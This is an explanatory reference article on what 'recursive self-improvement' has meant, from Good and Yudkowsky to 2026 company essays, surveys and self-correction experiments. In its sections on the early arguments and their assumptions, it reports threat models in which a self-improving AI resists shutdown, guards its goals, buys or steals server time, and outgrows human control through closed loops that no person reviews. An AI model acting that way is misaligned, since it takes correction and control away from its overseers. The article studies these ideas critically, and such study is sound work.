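# What "Recursive Self-Improvement" Now Refers To, and Why the Difference Matters

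## What recursive self-improvement first meant

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves itself, or builds a better successor, and so becomes better at making the next improvement. The statistician I. J. Good (1965) argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. For decades, mostly futurists and a handful of AI researchers discussed the subject. AI companies and lawmakers now use the phrase too, and they apply it to at least four processes, ranging from a chatbot revising its own draft to AI systems doing the research behind the next AI. The fear attached to the phrase comes from Good's argument, whose premises need not hold for all of these processes.

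### The parts of an AI system

Most AI models today are neural networks, large mathematical functions that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. What a network does depends on its weights, the numbers (often many billions of them) that the function multiplies and adds. During training, a program sets these weights by repeatedly giving the network examples or tasks, scoring the results, and adjusting each weight slightly in the direction that would have raised the score. The weights usually stay fixed after that, so the model doesn't learn from the questions it answers unless someone trains it again.

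A model on its own only maps inputs to outputs. Engineers turn it into an agent by adding a harness, which consists of prompts, tools, memory and control code. The harness lets the model search files, run a program, read the error message and try again. A better harness can improve the whole system's performance a good deal without improving the model itself, whose weights stay the same.

Improvement also needs an evaluator, which determines whether one version is better than another. The evaluator may be a test suite, a proof checker, a second model or a person. Without one, a program that rewrites itself has no way to keep the good rewrites and discard the bad ones. If the evaluator is inaccurate, the program may keep rewrites that make it worse.

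### Repetition and recursion

Recursion, in the sense that matters here, requires each round of improvement to increase the ability that produces the next round's improvements. An optimizing compiler, which rewrites other programs so that they run faster, does not meet this requirement. Running it a second time on the same code achieves little more than the first. Running it on itself makes it finish sooner, but it still finds the same improvements as before. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) puts such compilers at the bottom of its scale because they may make a great many improvements but never get better at finding them.

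Yudkowsky makes the same distinction between "weakly" and "strongly" self-improving processes. In a weakly self-improving process, a roughly constant improver works on accumulating material. His examples are evolution working on genes and human brains working on knowledge. Each discovery makes others easier, so knowledge can grow exponentially, but the brain itself has hardly changed since modern humans appeared. In a strongly self-improving process, the gains go into the improver itself, and Yudkowsky knew of no natural process that works this way.

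Speed therefore does not distinguish the two. Human culture has grown explosively without any rewiring of the brain, and Yudkowsky expected a strongly self-improving machine to improve slowly at first, because the intelligence doing the improving would start out very weak.

### From Good to Bostrom

The hope of building such a machine is about as old as AI research. In *Self-improving AI*, John Storrs Hall (2007) notes that self-improvement was among the topics proposed for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name. He also recalls Alan Turing's suggestion of a "child machine" that people could teach until it reached adult intelligence. Hall adds that attempts to build a system that improves itself indefinitely failed for half a century, and that the belief that it could be done came to be called, dismissively, the bootstrap fallacy.

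Good developed his version in talks in 1962 and 1963, according to a note of his reproduced in the blog post *Good 1964*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could do the same in turn. The passage describes machines designing better successors, not a program editing its own code, and the first designer in the series is already beyond human level at everything. Good did not expect programming alone to produce that first machine, since he thought its builders would have to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both.

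Good was hopeful about the result. He claimed that human survival depends on building the machine early (the first entry in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). In his best-known line, he wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later quotations tend to drop this condition, which appears in the Bookmate excerpt from Nick Bostrom's book.

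Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, located the improvement within a single mind. His "seed AI" is a system designed from the start to understand its own workings, change them, and so undergo "recursive self-improvement". His text is the earliest listed under that phrase in the chronology in Tom Cunningham's *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). The improvements are to the AI's own source code, from low-level routines up to the way it forms concepts. At first the programmers do nearly everything, and the AI tunes small parts of itself against simple measures that they supply. Later the AI takes over a real share of the work, but the programmers' creativity still drives progress. Later still, both make the same kinds of improvements, though the programmers are better at it.

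Open-ended self-improvement, as Yudkowsky calls it, goes further. He compares it to a ladder and asks whether climbing one rung reveals enough new improvements to reach the next. If it does, a small first step can have disproportionately large effects. He called recursive self-improvement "not a cheap way to achieve AI", and expected strong effects only once a system had general intelligence and a deep understanding of its own design.

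Around the same time, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine (2003), a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite would be beneficial. LessWrong's *Seed AI* page calls it a rigorous specification for the kind of machine Yudkowsky described.

Good and Yudkowsky wrote about what such a machine could do, while Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, asked what it would be inclined to do. Much of the later argument that such machines are dangerous relies on his answer. He starts with an agent that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. It keeps driving in a circle, using up time and fuel and gaining nothing by its own standard. Omohundro calls such a flaw a vulnerability. Evolution removes only the vulnerabilities that animals actually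 encounter, but a system that can inspect and change itself has an incentive to remove any it can foresee.

Under Omohundro's theorem, an agent with no vulnerabilities left behaves like the rational agent of economics textbooks. It has a utility function that encodes its preferences and a separate set of probabilities that encode its beliefs, and it chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Since more matter, energy, space and time help with almost any goal, he derives four "drives": towards efficiency, self-preservation, acquiring resources, and creativity in finding new ways to raise its utility. Explicit goals to the contrary can override them, though with some loss. Efficiency leads the system to improve its algorithms, data compression and compiler. *Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, the abstract of a talk he gave at Stanford that October, extends the list to programming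 languages, instruction sets and hardware architectures. But the system protects its utility function from change, because a different function would make it act badly by its present standard. It copies the function and locks the copies away.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's paragraph into explicit premises. By AI he means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, by AI+ one more intelligent than any human, and by AI++ one as far beyond the cleverest human as that person is beyond a mouse. There will be AI before long; if there is AI, there will soon be AI+; if there is AI+, there will soon be AI++. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, unwillingness or active prevention. The step to AI+ depends on people reaching AI by a method they can extend, such as a learning algorithm that they can go on refining. (Human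 reproduction also creates human-level intelligence, he points out, but better sex does not produce geniuses.)

The step to AI++ depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10% more capable than the one that designed it, capability after *n* generations is 1.1ⁿ times the starting level, which passes 100 times at the 49th generation. In Chalmers's example of how the thesis could fail, a 10% gain yields a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. That process is still recursive, but it produces no explosion, because capability levels off about 21% above the starting point.

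Chalmers also showed that the argument does not require the concept of intelligence. It requires some capacity, perhaps programming ability, that brings a proportionate ability to build systems with more of the same capacity. That capacity must also go along with others that people care about. On this account, improvement occurs across a series of systems, each built by the one before. The first system need not be at human level. Chalmers mentions Gödel machines as a theoretical example of a lower starting point, though no one had built one and he saw large practical obstacles.

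Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) widened the idea again. An AI, or a whole population of AIs, might rewrite its own code, write a successor, write an entirely new AI, build a better chip factory, or earn money and buy more server time. All of these count because they add to the total problem-solving capability available for the next round. Yudkowsky wanted to know how large the returns are when a system reinvests its cognitive gains in further gains. He also thought that Good had required more than the argument needs. Natural selection produced human intelligence without being able to write a paper on computer science, he argued, so a machine might begin the process while still well behind people at most things. Yudkowsky, who helped popularize the phrase, came to prefer a broad meaning because a narrow one might exclude a machine that mattered, so loose use of the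 phrase is not purely a recent habit.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) traces the development of a seed AI within a single project. In the passage that Cunningham quotes, an early version of the AI designs an improved version of itself, and the process may continue until it results in an intelligence explosion. Bostrom models the rate of improvement as "optimization power", the effort put into improving the system, divided by "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to that effort. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 6*, people and money supply the effort at first. At the "crossover", the system itself begins to supply much of it, and the recursive feedback starts only after that.

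### Seven assumptions behind the argument

*Against the singularity hypothesis* reduces this argument to three claims: some quantity (in this case, the general intelligence of artificial agents) will grow, the growth will accelerate, and the acceleration will lead to a break in human history. These claims describe the intelligence explosion but don't explain why anyone should fear it. The list below is this reference's reconstruction, which joins the claims about growth to the claims about goals and control. No single author states all of it.

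1. *One system improves itself.* The gains stay inside one machine or one project and accumulate there. Yudkowsky's seed AI is a single mind, and in 2002 he thought it possible that no project would ever choose to divide its hardware among several. Good and Chalmers need less than this, since a line of machines that each design the next would serve. The economist Robin Hanson disputed the assumption outright. In Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, he imagines a firm called UberTool whose tools keep improving one another, as a way of asking how plausible it is for any one party to pull away from everyone else. Much turns on whether improvements travel. Early humans left chimpanzees behind, Yudkowsky observes, because human genetic improvements never entered the chimpanzee gene pool. China, by contrast, has grown faster than Australia by importing knowledge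 that others had already produced. If AI designs are too different to share improvements and the leading projects keep secrets, the first to reach self-sustaining returns wins outright; if AIs trade improvements freely, the laggards catch up. Yudkowsky leaned towards a single winner, though he granted that the fast progress of open-source chess programs had moved him some way towards Hanson.

2. *Its gains reach its ability to improve.* Good gets this by definition, because a machine better at every intellectual activity is better at designing machines. For any more modest system it becomes a question of fact. Chalmers allows that more intelligent systems need not be better designers, and that a runaway gain in programming ability might leave the ability to solve scientific or social problems where it was. Yudkowsky's account from 2002 has a similar gap in it: a gain feeds back only through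 those components that the AI is already able to rework, and if these are few and small, the feedback is small too.

3. *Returns do not shrink quickly.* This is the proportionality thesis, which Chalmers calls the most crucial assumption in the argument. In its favour he notes that modest differences between people seem to produce large differences in what they design: Turing gave the world the computer, and the average person designs nothing of importance. Yudkowsky sets out the opposing case in order to reject it. Most search problems demand exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance, so an AI that reinvests its gains would get less and less back, and the process would fizzle. His reply comes from evolution, which did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. *Levels of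 Self-Improvement in AI* falls somewhere between these positions: returns diminish at every level, from hardware to learning methods, but gains at some thirty sublevels could multiply. Bostrom's argument for a rapid rise did not persuade everyone who studied it either. One reader in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion objected that spare hardware and unread text give a one-off boost, and that developers had probably used both up already.

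4. *Software alone is enough.* If every round had to wait for a new generation of chips, the loop could turn no faster than the factories. In Yudkowsky's fast scenario the AI rewrites its own software, or buys or steals time on servers that already exist, and needs no new chip factory first. Strictly, then, he assumes better software plus whatever hardware is within reach. The other authors give hardware a larger part. Chalmers thought software the main bottleneck on the way to human-level AI, but he pairs Good's argument with the "speed explosion" that Ray Solomonoff described in 1985, in which AIs design faster processors. If speed doubles after every two years of work as the machines experience it, the doublings take two years, then one, then six months, and an endless series of them fits into four years unless physics intervenes. Omohundro, too, goes on from software to machines that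 redesign their physical structure.

5. *No person approves the steps.* The argument requires a closed loop, in which the system proposes, checks and adopts its own changes. Yudkowsky's open-ended self-improvement begins where progress can continue in the absence of human programmers. Bostrom's crossover marks something slightly different, namely who supplies the effort. A system could do nearly all the work of improving itself while people still signed off on every change, and the early texts seldom separate the two. Yudkowsky comes near it in 2013, when he expects a safety-minded project to have its AI prove that a self-modification preserves the important qualities of its design, and to lose time against less careful rivals as a result. Chalmers treats human refusal as a live possibility and thinks a lack of motivation, on the part of people or of the machines, the likeliest thing to stop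 the process.

6. *The system pursues goals and preserves them.* Omohundro is the main source for this. His example is a chess program that resists being switched off, although its programmer never thought of such a thing, because a program that no longer runs wins no games. Yudkowsky restates the point as two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that high intelligence can go with almost any goal, and the instrumental convergence thesis that almost any goal gives a system reason to gather resources and to keep the goal unchanged. Both appear in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university seminar's map of the case for expecting catastrophe. Good's argument needs no goals at all, only a capable designer. Chalmers adopts goals as a working assumption and concedes that it may be a kind of anthropomorphism. He can imagine an AI that answers questions and has no goals of its own, but he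 doubts that everyone would stop there. Stable goals are also what Yudkowsky's hopes rest on, since a machine that started with good ones would keep them through every later version.

7. *There is little warning.* Yudkowsky concludes that plans which rely on people reacting to AIs and restraining them are unlikely to work for long, because the machines could outgrow human control on a timescale that seems short to people. One step in his fast scenario waits on a mail-order laboratory that needs 72 hours. In the slower scenario, whose argument he attributes to Hanson, the world economy doubles in somewhere between a month and a year, and people have some chance to respond. Chalmers commits himself only to decades for each step beyond human level, which he considers conservative. To show how a small difference in mechanism can decide the matter, Yudkowsky describes the first self-sustaining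 nuclear reaction, in Chicago in December 1942, while disclaiming any argument by analogy. Each neutron there led on average to 1.0006 more, the output doubled every two minutes, and Enrico Fermi's team shut the pile down after 28 minutes. They had that long because a small fraction of the neutrons arrived late. With the same ratio and no delay, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

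## What the phrase is used for now

In May 2026, the news site Axios used "recursive self-improvement" to mean AI that helps speed up AI research. By that definition it had already begun, since Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, saw signs of it. In September, Scribner's *What "RSI" means* (2026), also in Axios, defined the phrase as a model's ability to build better versions of itself "without human guidance" and said that it had not arrived. The two articles reached different conclusions because they used different definitions.

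AI companies differ in the same way. According to the Associated Press' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some leading companies count any use of AI feedback to improve models, while others count only fully autonomous improvement. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the agency that a kind of recursive self-improvement has been happening for years, since people use each generation of models to write code for the next. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, described the autonomous kind, in which an AI designs the next system, that system designs the one after, and the pace rises because AI works much faster than people. Both men mean automated AI research, but they differ on how autonomous it must be. The fear, as Thickstun noted, is about a runaway superintelligence, which years of AI-assisted coding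 have not produced.

### A successor or a speed-up

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, did much to spread the phrase that year. In it, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark use the phrase narrowly, for an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". They add that AI cannot do this yet and may never be able to.

The essay describes five stages. Until 2023, people at Anthropic wrote all the code. Then they began pasting in short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 coding agents wrote and edited whole files. Agents now run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents. In the last stage, which the essay calls "closing the loop" and does not date, agents would build and train models, so that Claude continuously improved Claude.

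Favaro and Clark describe three possible futures. In the first, which they think unlikely, the trend stalls, perhaps because more data and computing do not produce a great researcher's judgement, or because chips and electricity run short. In the second, which is where they think things are heading, AI does most of the development work while people choose the directions and judge the results. The pace then depends on the work AI has not sped up, such as human review of code, which has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. In the third, AI systems build their own successors, the supply of computing determines how fast AI improves, and faults that are rare in today's models could compound over the generations until people lose control.

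Even then, Favaro and Clark expect human effort to move to overseeing and verifying a "virtual lab" run by AI systems. Their definition therefore specifies who designs and builds the successor but not who approves it, a gap also found in the older texts.

*Import AI 460*, Clark's newsletter that month, split the phrase in two (Clark, 2026). The "maximalist" version is an AI that autonomously designs its successor, and Clark gave this a 60% chance by the end of 2028. The "prosaic" version is a compounding speed-up in the productivity of the AI companies themselves. Clark argued that "prosaic RSI has started at Anthropic" (RSI is the usual abbreviation), citing the company's figures on how much code it merges, but conceded that this evidence was not conclusive. A rise in merged code shows that output grew but doesn't show that the gains compound. Given the two meanings, Clark could write in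 the same month that recursive self-improvement had not arrived and that it had started, without contradicting himself. The essay also invites confusion because it defines the bare phrase as full autonomy and then refers to "full recursive self-improvement", as if there were a partial kind.

### How much counts as the "self"

Researchers at Google DeepMind use the phrase more widely. For Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, it covers any process in which AI helps its own research and development, so that the improved systems help even more. On the narrowest reading, they write, AI systems produce better code and designs for their successors, chips included. They add two further routes and name all three after human evolution:

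- *Genetic* improvement works on code and blueprints, which limit what a system could do given ideal data and computing.
- *Memetic* improvement works through data. A proof, a software tool or a chain of reasoning saves later systems the effort of producing it again, and developers can train the next model on it. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, reached superhuman play this way while its design stayed fixed.
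- *Cooperative* improvement works through division of labour. Agents that specialise use fewer resources, and the group reinvests what it saves. Einstein, the paper remarks, could not have derived general relativity if he had had to farm or hunt to survive. Genewein and colleagues doubt that this route matters much yet, because "specialised" agents today are often one general model with different prompts.

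According to a footnote, "self" means only that the process refers back to itself, and "auto-improvement" would do as well. The thing that improves may then be AI development as a whole. On this reading, weak loops are "arguably already at play", including AI-assisted chip design and software that searches for good training settings. The second example fits poorly because, like the optimizing compiler, such software can improve one model after another without getting better at tuning.

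A survey from October 2026 draws the boundary around a single agent instead. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, require that a system modify itself, retain the changes, and use the updated version both for later tasks and for further changes. They write the system at round *t* as A*ₜ* = (M*ₜ*, H*ₜ*), where M is the model with its weights and H the harness. One round is then

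A*ₜ₊₁* = R(A*ₜ*, F(P(A*ₜ*))).

P proposes a changed version, F returns that version with feedback on it, and R selects what to keep. Methods differ in nine settings, including who writes the change, whether a new version descends from one earlier version or several, and what result a change must achieve before the system keeps it.

This definition excludes a model that rewrites an answer and retains nothing, which Zhou and colleagues treat as ordinary work on a task. It includes systems with little autonomy, because a separate "teacher" program may write the changes and people may choose the tests. It also doesn't require A*ₜ₊₁* to be better than A*ₜ* at proposing changes. The survey presents the possibility of such improvement as the appeal of these methods, whereas Good and Yudkowsky based their whole argument on it.

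The LessWrong post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* distinguishes two versions by whether the AI keeps its identity. In the "easy" version, AIs replace human researchers and develop other, better AIs. In the "hard" version, an AI changes itself in some way other than adjusting its weights, and becomes more efficient while keeping its memories and goals. GPT-5 training GPT-6 would be an example of the easy version. The hard version would require GPT-5 to turn itself into something else without losing what it knows, which may be impossible for neural networks. The post claims that the hard version carries no danger of misalignment (an AI having goals its makers did not intend), because it creates no successor. That is true only if the original goals were good, since the hard version is defined as keeping whatever goals the AI already had.

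One commenter asked how a new version of oneself differs from a successor. Another called the distinction "more of a continuum" and pointed to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which some people say writes most of the code for its own improvements. The post's labels also conflict with Clark's, since he uses "maximalist" for what the post calls "easy".

### What improves, and who validates it

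Two questions sort these uses better than any pair of labels. Both come from *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers posted between 2024 and July 2026.

Chen and colleagues classify systems by what they improve and by who validates the improvement. A system can improve its behaviour while in use, its weights through a phase of training, its evaluator, or the research process itself. With a human *in* the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human *on* the loop, a test suite, proof checker or second model scores the changes automatically, while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, no person reviews the changes. Chen and colleagues equate this with Anthropic's "closing the loop", although in Favaro and Clark's account of that future, people still verify the AI's work.

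The survey counts 393 papers on improvement during use, 340 on training, 318 on evaluators, 139 on automated research, and 60 on theory, limits and safety. Nearly all of the work has a human on the loop and a fixed external evaluator, which the survey calls "bounded self-refinement". It reserves "open-ended" recursive self-improvement for systems that also change the criteria or machinery of improvement. Closed loops are rare in every category. Chen and colleagues worry most about closed loops in which the system rewrites its own definition of "better", because no fixed standard then remains for judging the result.

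The counts reflect how the survey searched for papers more than the makeup of the field. A first search found 871 papers. A second targeted work on evaluators, on updating weights during use and on training from tasks that a model sets itself. It added 379 papers, so the large number for evaluators is partly an artefact of the search. About 54 of those 379 are off topic but remain in the totals. One annotator classified the papers and made corrections with the help of keyword rules, though the survey releases every assignment for others to check. Most of the papers (74%) date from 2026, which is too recent for citations to show which will last.

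The survey also covers little of what happens inside companies, which publish only what they choose. This matters most for the closed loops, since the companies with the most advanced systems may have the most reason not to disclose them. Chen and colleagues admit that answering the second question establishes who checks a change against the current standard, but not whether that standard is still the right one.

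### Four processes

The survey's first category is too broad for judging danger. It groups a model that polishes a draft with an agent that rewrites its own tools, although only the new tools persist after the task ends. Splitting the category by what persists separates the two. Every process needs an evaluator, so the evaluator fits better as a question to ask about each process than as a separate process. These changes result in four processes.

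| Process | What changes | What remains when the task is over |
|---|---|---|
| Answer revision | The model's output, after it criticises its own draft | A better answer; the system is as it was |
| Self-generated training data | Weights, through training on examples, tasks or scores that a model produced | A retrained model or a successor |
| Self-modification | The system's harness, weights or architecture, at its own hands | A changed system that starts the next task |
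| Automated AI research | Methods, experiments and new models | Knowledge and successors that others can use |

Any of the four can run with a person in the loop, on the loop or absent. Anthropic's definition, Clark's two versions and the "easy" version from LessWrong belong in the last row. The "hard" version from LessWrong is an extreme form of self-modification. Zhou and colleagues cover the second and third rows, but only where the system keeps and uses the changes. Genewein and colleagues' memetic route falls in the second row, and their genetic route falls in the third and fourth.

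Some cases are hard to classify. A coding agent's harness might load a file of standing instructions at the start of each session and allow the agent to edit it. After breaking a program, the agent adds a line telling itself to run the tests before saving. This is self-modification, because the file is part of the harness and the new line will persist into later sessions, though it resembles answer revision in that the agent has only written a few words and its weights are unchanged. Zhou and colleagues would class the edit as a change to context, one of several targets outside the weights. If a separate optimizer instead reads the record of the agent's runs and rewrites the instructions, as in GEPA, a method they describe, "self" no longer quite fits.

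Who validates the new line depends on how the agent is set up. A developer may read every line before the harness loads it. Or the harness may replay old tasks and keep the lines that raise the success rate, while the developer occasionally checks the results. Or the agent may judge the line itself, and the next session simply loads it. This last setup is a closed loop, the most autonomous class in the survey, but it needs little engineering and doesn't make the underlying model more capable. It is recursive in the demanding sense only if the new lines make the agent better at writing lines. An instruction about how to diagnose its own mistakes might do that, but an instruction to run the tests would not.

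### How the phrase spread in 2026

According to the Associated Press, Elon Musk said in March that each Grok model from his company xAI "is built by the one before it", but that people were still involved. In April a workshop on recursive self-improvement met in Rio de Janeiro alongside ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Its organisers included Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed the Gödel machine, and its website described recursive self-improvement as "no longer a speculative vision". The ICLR abstract extends the phrase to agents that rewrite their prompts, robots that patch their controllers, and inference-time scaling (using more computation on each answer). ICLR's *Accepted Papers* lists 110 papers, on topics from automated AI research to agents that improve the look of academic presentations.

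Researchers were already publishing many such papers. The number found in the survey's first search rose from fewer than ten a quarter in early 2024 to about 500 in the second quarter of 2026.

The phrase "erupted" on social media after Anthropic's essay, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI announced that it too saw "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in current systems. It must have been using the phrase broadly, since even the automated "research intern" it unveiled in September works under human direction. The Japanese company Sakana AI opened an RSI Lab.

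The venture-capital firm GV co-led a $650 million investment in a start-up called Recursive Superintelligence, at a valuation of $4.65 billion. GV's *Recursive Superintelligence* justifies the investment on the grounds that "AI is code, and now AI can code". The announcement promises a system that rewrites its own codebase, which is self-modification, and then names the science of AI as its first subject, which is automated AI research. Two of the start-up's founders, Jeff Clune and Yuandong Tian, are among the eight speakers listed for the ICLR workshop.

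*RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, who saw some marketing and "a lot of very sincere beliefs" in Anthropic's essay. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the critic Salvaggio (2026) tied the term to AI that writes code without supervision and to the financial boom around it. By then the phrase was being used loosely. When Chinese researchers released a benchmark for tuning low-level code on Huawei's chips, Clark wrote in *Import AI 482* that it would help China "do its own form of RSI". Faster chip code does help train later models, but if that is enough to count as RSI, then cheaper electricity and better cooling would count too.

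### One term or several

The case for a broad term is that the processes feed into one another. A model revises a solution until it passes a test, developers train the next model on that solution, and the next model writes code for a research project. Chen and colleagues note that updating weights during use now blurs the line between training and deployment. Yudkowsky already preferred a broad meaning. Under a definition that requires full autonomy, people would have nothing to report until no humans were involved. Clark's "prosaic" version at least gives them a term for progress toward that point.

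But a broad term makes it easy to mistake evidence for one process for evidence for another. A model's ability to fix its own essay is almost no evidence that it could design its successor. The consequences of failure also differ. A mistake in a revised answer disappears with the task, and developers can undo a bad update to the weights, but a corrupted instruction in a library that many agents share can spread. Chen and colleagues say that the processes "differ enormously in ambition and risk profile". The argument against the broad term seems stronger because, if the processes form a continuum, readers need to know where on it a given system lies, and the phrase alone does not indicate that.

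Replacing the phrase has proved difficult. Most of the terms that Cunningham collected from 28 publications have had only one user. The terms also refer to different kinds of things, including mechanisms, machines (such as a "superhuman AI researcher"), and economic results. William Nordhaus, for example, defines a singularity as growth above 20% a year, whatever the cause.

The forecaster Ajeya Cotra avoids the phrase and instead measures automation by what would happen if the humans or the AIs were removed. Her April 2026 essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence defines three milestones for any sector, including AI research. At *adequacy*, removing all the humans would no longer stop progress completely, though it might still be catastrophic. At *parity*, removing the AIs would slow the work more than removing the humans. At *supremacy*, removing the humans would speed up the work, as in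 chess, where a human partner is now only a hindrance. Cotra had earlier used a similar test, defining full automation of AI research as the point at which the leading company could fire its entire technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%.

These terms describe how much AI research depends on people, which "recursive self-improvement" leaves open. They don't specify whether each advance speeds up the next or who approves the results, and they don't cover a model that revises its own answers. They are also hard to apply, since no company will stop its researchers from working just to see whether AIs can continue without them. Nobody would hand research over to AIs that could only just keep it going, so the first milestone, adequacy, is likely to pass unnoticed. When Cotra wrote, she thought AI research had probably not reached adequacy, but she expected it to within a couple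 of years and said she would not be shocked to learn that it already had.

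## Models that revise their own answers

Answer revision, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own draft, is the simplest of the four processes. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) gave this loop its standard form. In one example, a user asks for a program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to N.

1. *Draft.* The model writes a loop that adds the numbers one at a time. For N = 100 it performs about a hundred additions.
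2. *Critique.* The harness sends the request and the draft back to the same model and asks for specific faults. The model replies that the loop is slow and that the formula N(N+1)/2 would be better.
3. *Rewrite.* The harness sends everything so far, critique included, and the model writes a program that uses the formula. It gets 5,050 from 100 × 101 / 2.
4. *Stop or repeat.* The harness repeats steps 2 and 3 until the critique finds nothing more to fix or the rounds run out. Madaan and colleagues allowed four.

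The model's weights stay the same throughout. Only its input changes, with a criticism added by step 3. The user keeps the faster program, but the model is no better at programming and may well write the slow loop again in a new session.

### The dispute over self-correction

Madaan and colleagues tried the loop on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, and scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average. The gains were largest on tasks where quality is a matter of preference. With revision, GPT-4's score for dialogue replies rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, while its score on school mathematics rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. The critique step was the weak point in mathematics, where ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the answers was that everything looked good.

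*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), from the same month, added a short memory. When an agent fails a task, it writes a note about what went wrong, and the harness puts the note into the prompt for the next attempt, keeping between one and three notes at a time. These agents completed 130 of 134 household tasks in a text-based game and solved 91% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test on which GPT-4 alone had solved 80%. But the agent needs a signal that it has failed. On one set of questions, a program supplied this signal by comparing each answer with the correct one.

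Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) objected to that kind of help in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. In some earlier experiments, the loop had stopped as soon as the answer matched the key, so it could never turn a right answer into a wrong one. With the key, GPT-4's score on the school mathematics test GSM8K rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. Without it, the score fell to 91.5% after one round of revision and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's score on commonsense questions fell further, from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round, apparently because asking it to look for problems pushed it towards another plausible option.

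Huang and colleagues also attributed some of the gains in *Self-Refine* to a poor first prompt. One task was to write a sentence containing up to 30 given words, and the critique prompt spelled out requirements that the first prompt had left vague. When they put those requirements into the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8%, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%. They also objected that revision uses extra computation that could be used in other ways. On GSM8K, having copies of a model debate their answers scored 83.0% using nine responses, while a majority vote among nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

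Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, studied how best to use computation at answer time. They accepted that prompting alone did not make a model good at revising, so they trained one on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. Its accuracy on competition mathematics rose gradually over successive revisions. It still turned about 38% of its right answers into wrong ones, and the system needed a vote or a separately trained verifier to pick the best answer from the sequence.

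Successive revisions worked best on easy questions, and a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts worked best on harder ones. By choosing the mixture to suit the question, Snell and colleagues matched the usual method (sample many answers and keep the one the verifier scores highest) with as little as a quarter of the computation. Extra computation at answer time could let a model outperform one about 14 times larger on questions it could sometimes solve, but barely helped on the hardest questions. Performance therefore depends on computation as well as weights, and a test for dangerous abilities that allows little computation can underestimate them, though the extra computation mostly draws out ability the model already has.

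### When a second look helps

Newer work has asked which tasks benefit from self-correction, rather than whether it works in general. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models reconsider their answers on six benchmarks with no outside feedback. The clearest gains came on Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problems. Each problem is a list of conditions such as "A is true or B is false", and the solver must find values that satisfy all of them. Finding a solution can take a long search, but checking one takes a single pass through the list.

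The results for Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, show the contrast. The last two columns give shares of all questions.

| Task | First answer correct | Correct after revision | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT problems | 75.6% | 93.6% | 17.9% | 0.0% |
| Hard reasoning puzzles, multiple choice | 35.0% | 34.5% | 12.75% | 13.25% |
| Expert-level questions, multiple choice | 11.0% | 13.5% | 11.0% | 8.5% |

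The model fixed many wrong answers on all three, but it left correct answers alone only on SAT, which was also the only one with a statistically significant gain. Two other models rated the types of reasoning puzzle by how easily a solver can check an answer, and the types rated easier to check tended to show larger gains. Stav and colleagues did not test whether a vote among independent answers would have done as well for the same money, so Huang and colleagues' objection about cost remains unanswered.

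These results fit the 2023 finding better than they first appear to. A SAT problem comes with its own evaluator, because the question states the conditions an answer must meet and the model only has to check them. The results are harder to reconcile with *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026), which argues that a model rereading its own answer receives no new information about the right one, so a second pass amounts to drawing another answer at random. That conclusion can't be true in general. Someone who multiplies two large numbers also receives no new information, in the technical sense, but ends up knowing the product. A second pass can likewise work out something implicit in the question.

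Their experiments are more convincing than the theory. Five models and a group of crowdworkers each did the same tasks twice. When guessing a film's rating from a review, the people cut their average squared error by 17.8% on the second pass, while every model's error grew, by between 5.1% and 29.2%. A prompt that invited disagreement caused part of this effect, and a more neutral wording shrank it without removing it. Even reliable feedback did not always help. When told only that its answer to a four-option question was wrong, DeepSeek-R1 found the right one 41.3% of the time and Llama-3.1-405B 16.8%, compared with the third of the time expected from guessing among the remaining options.

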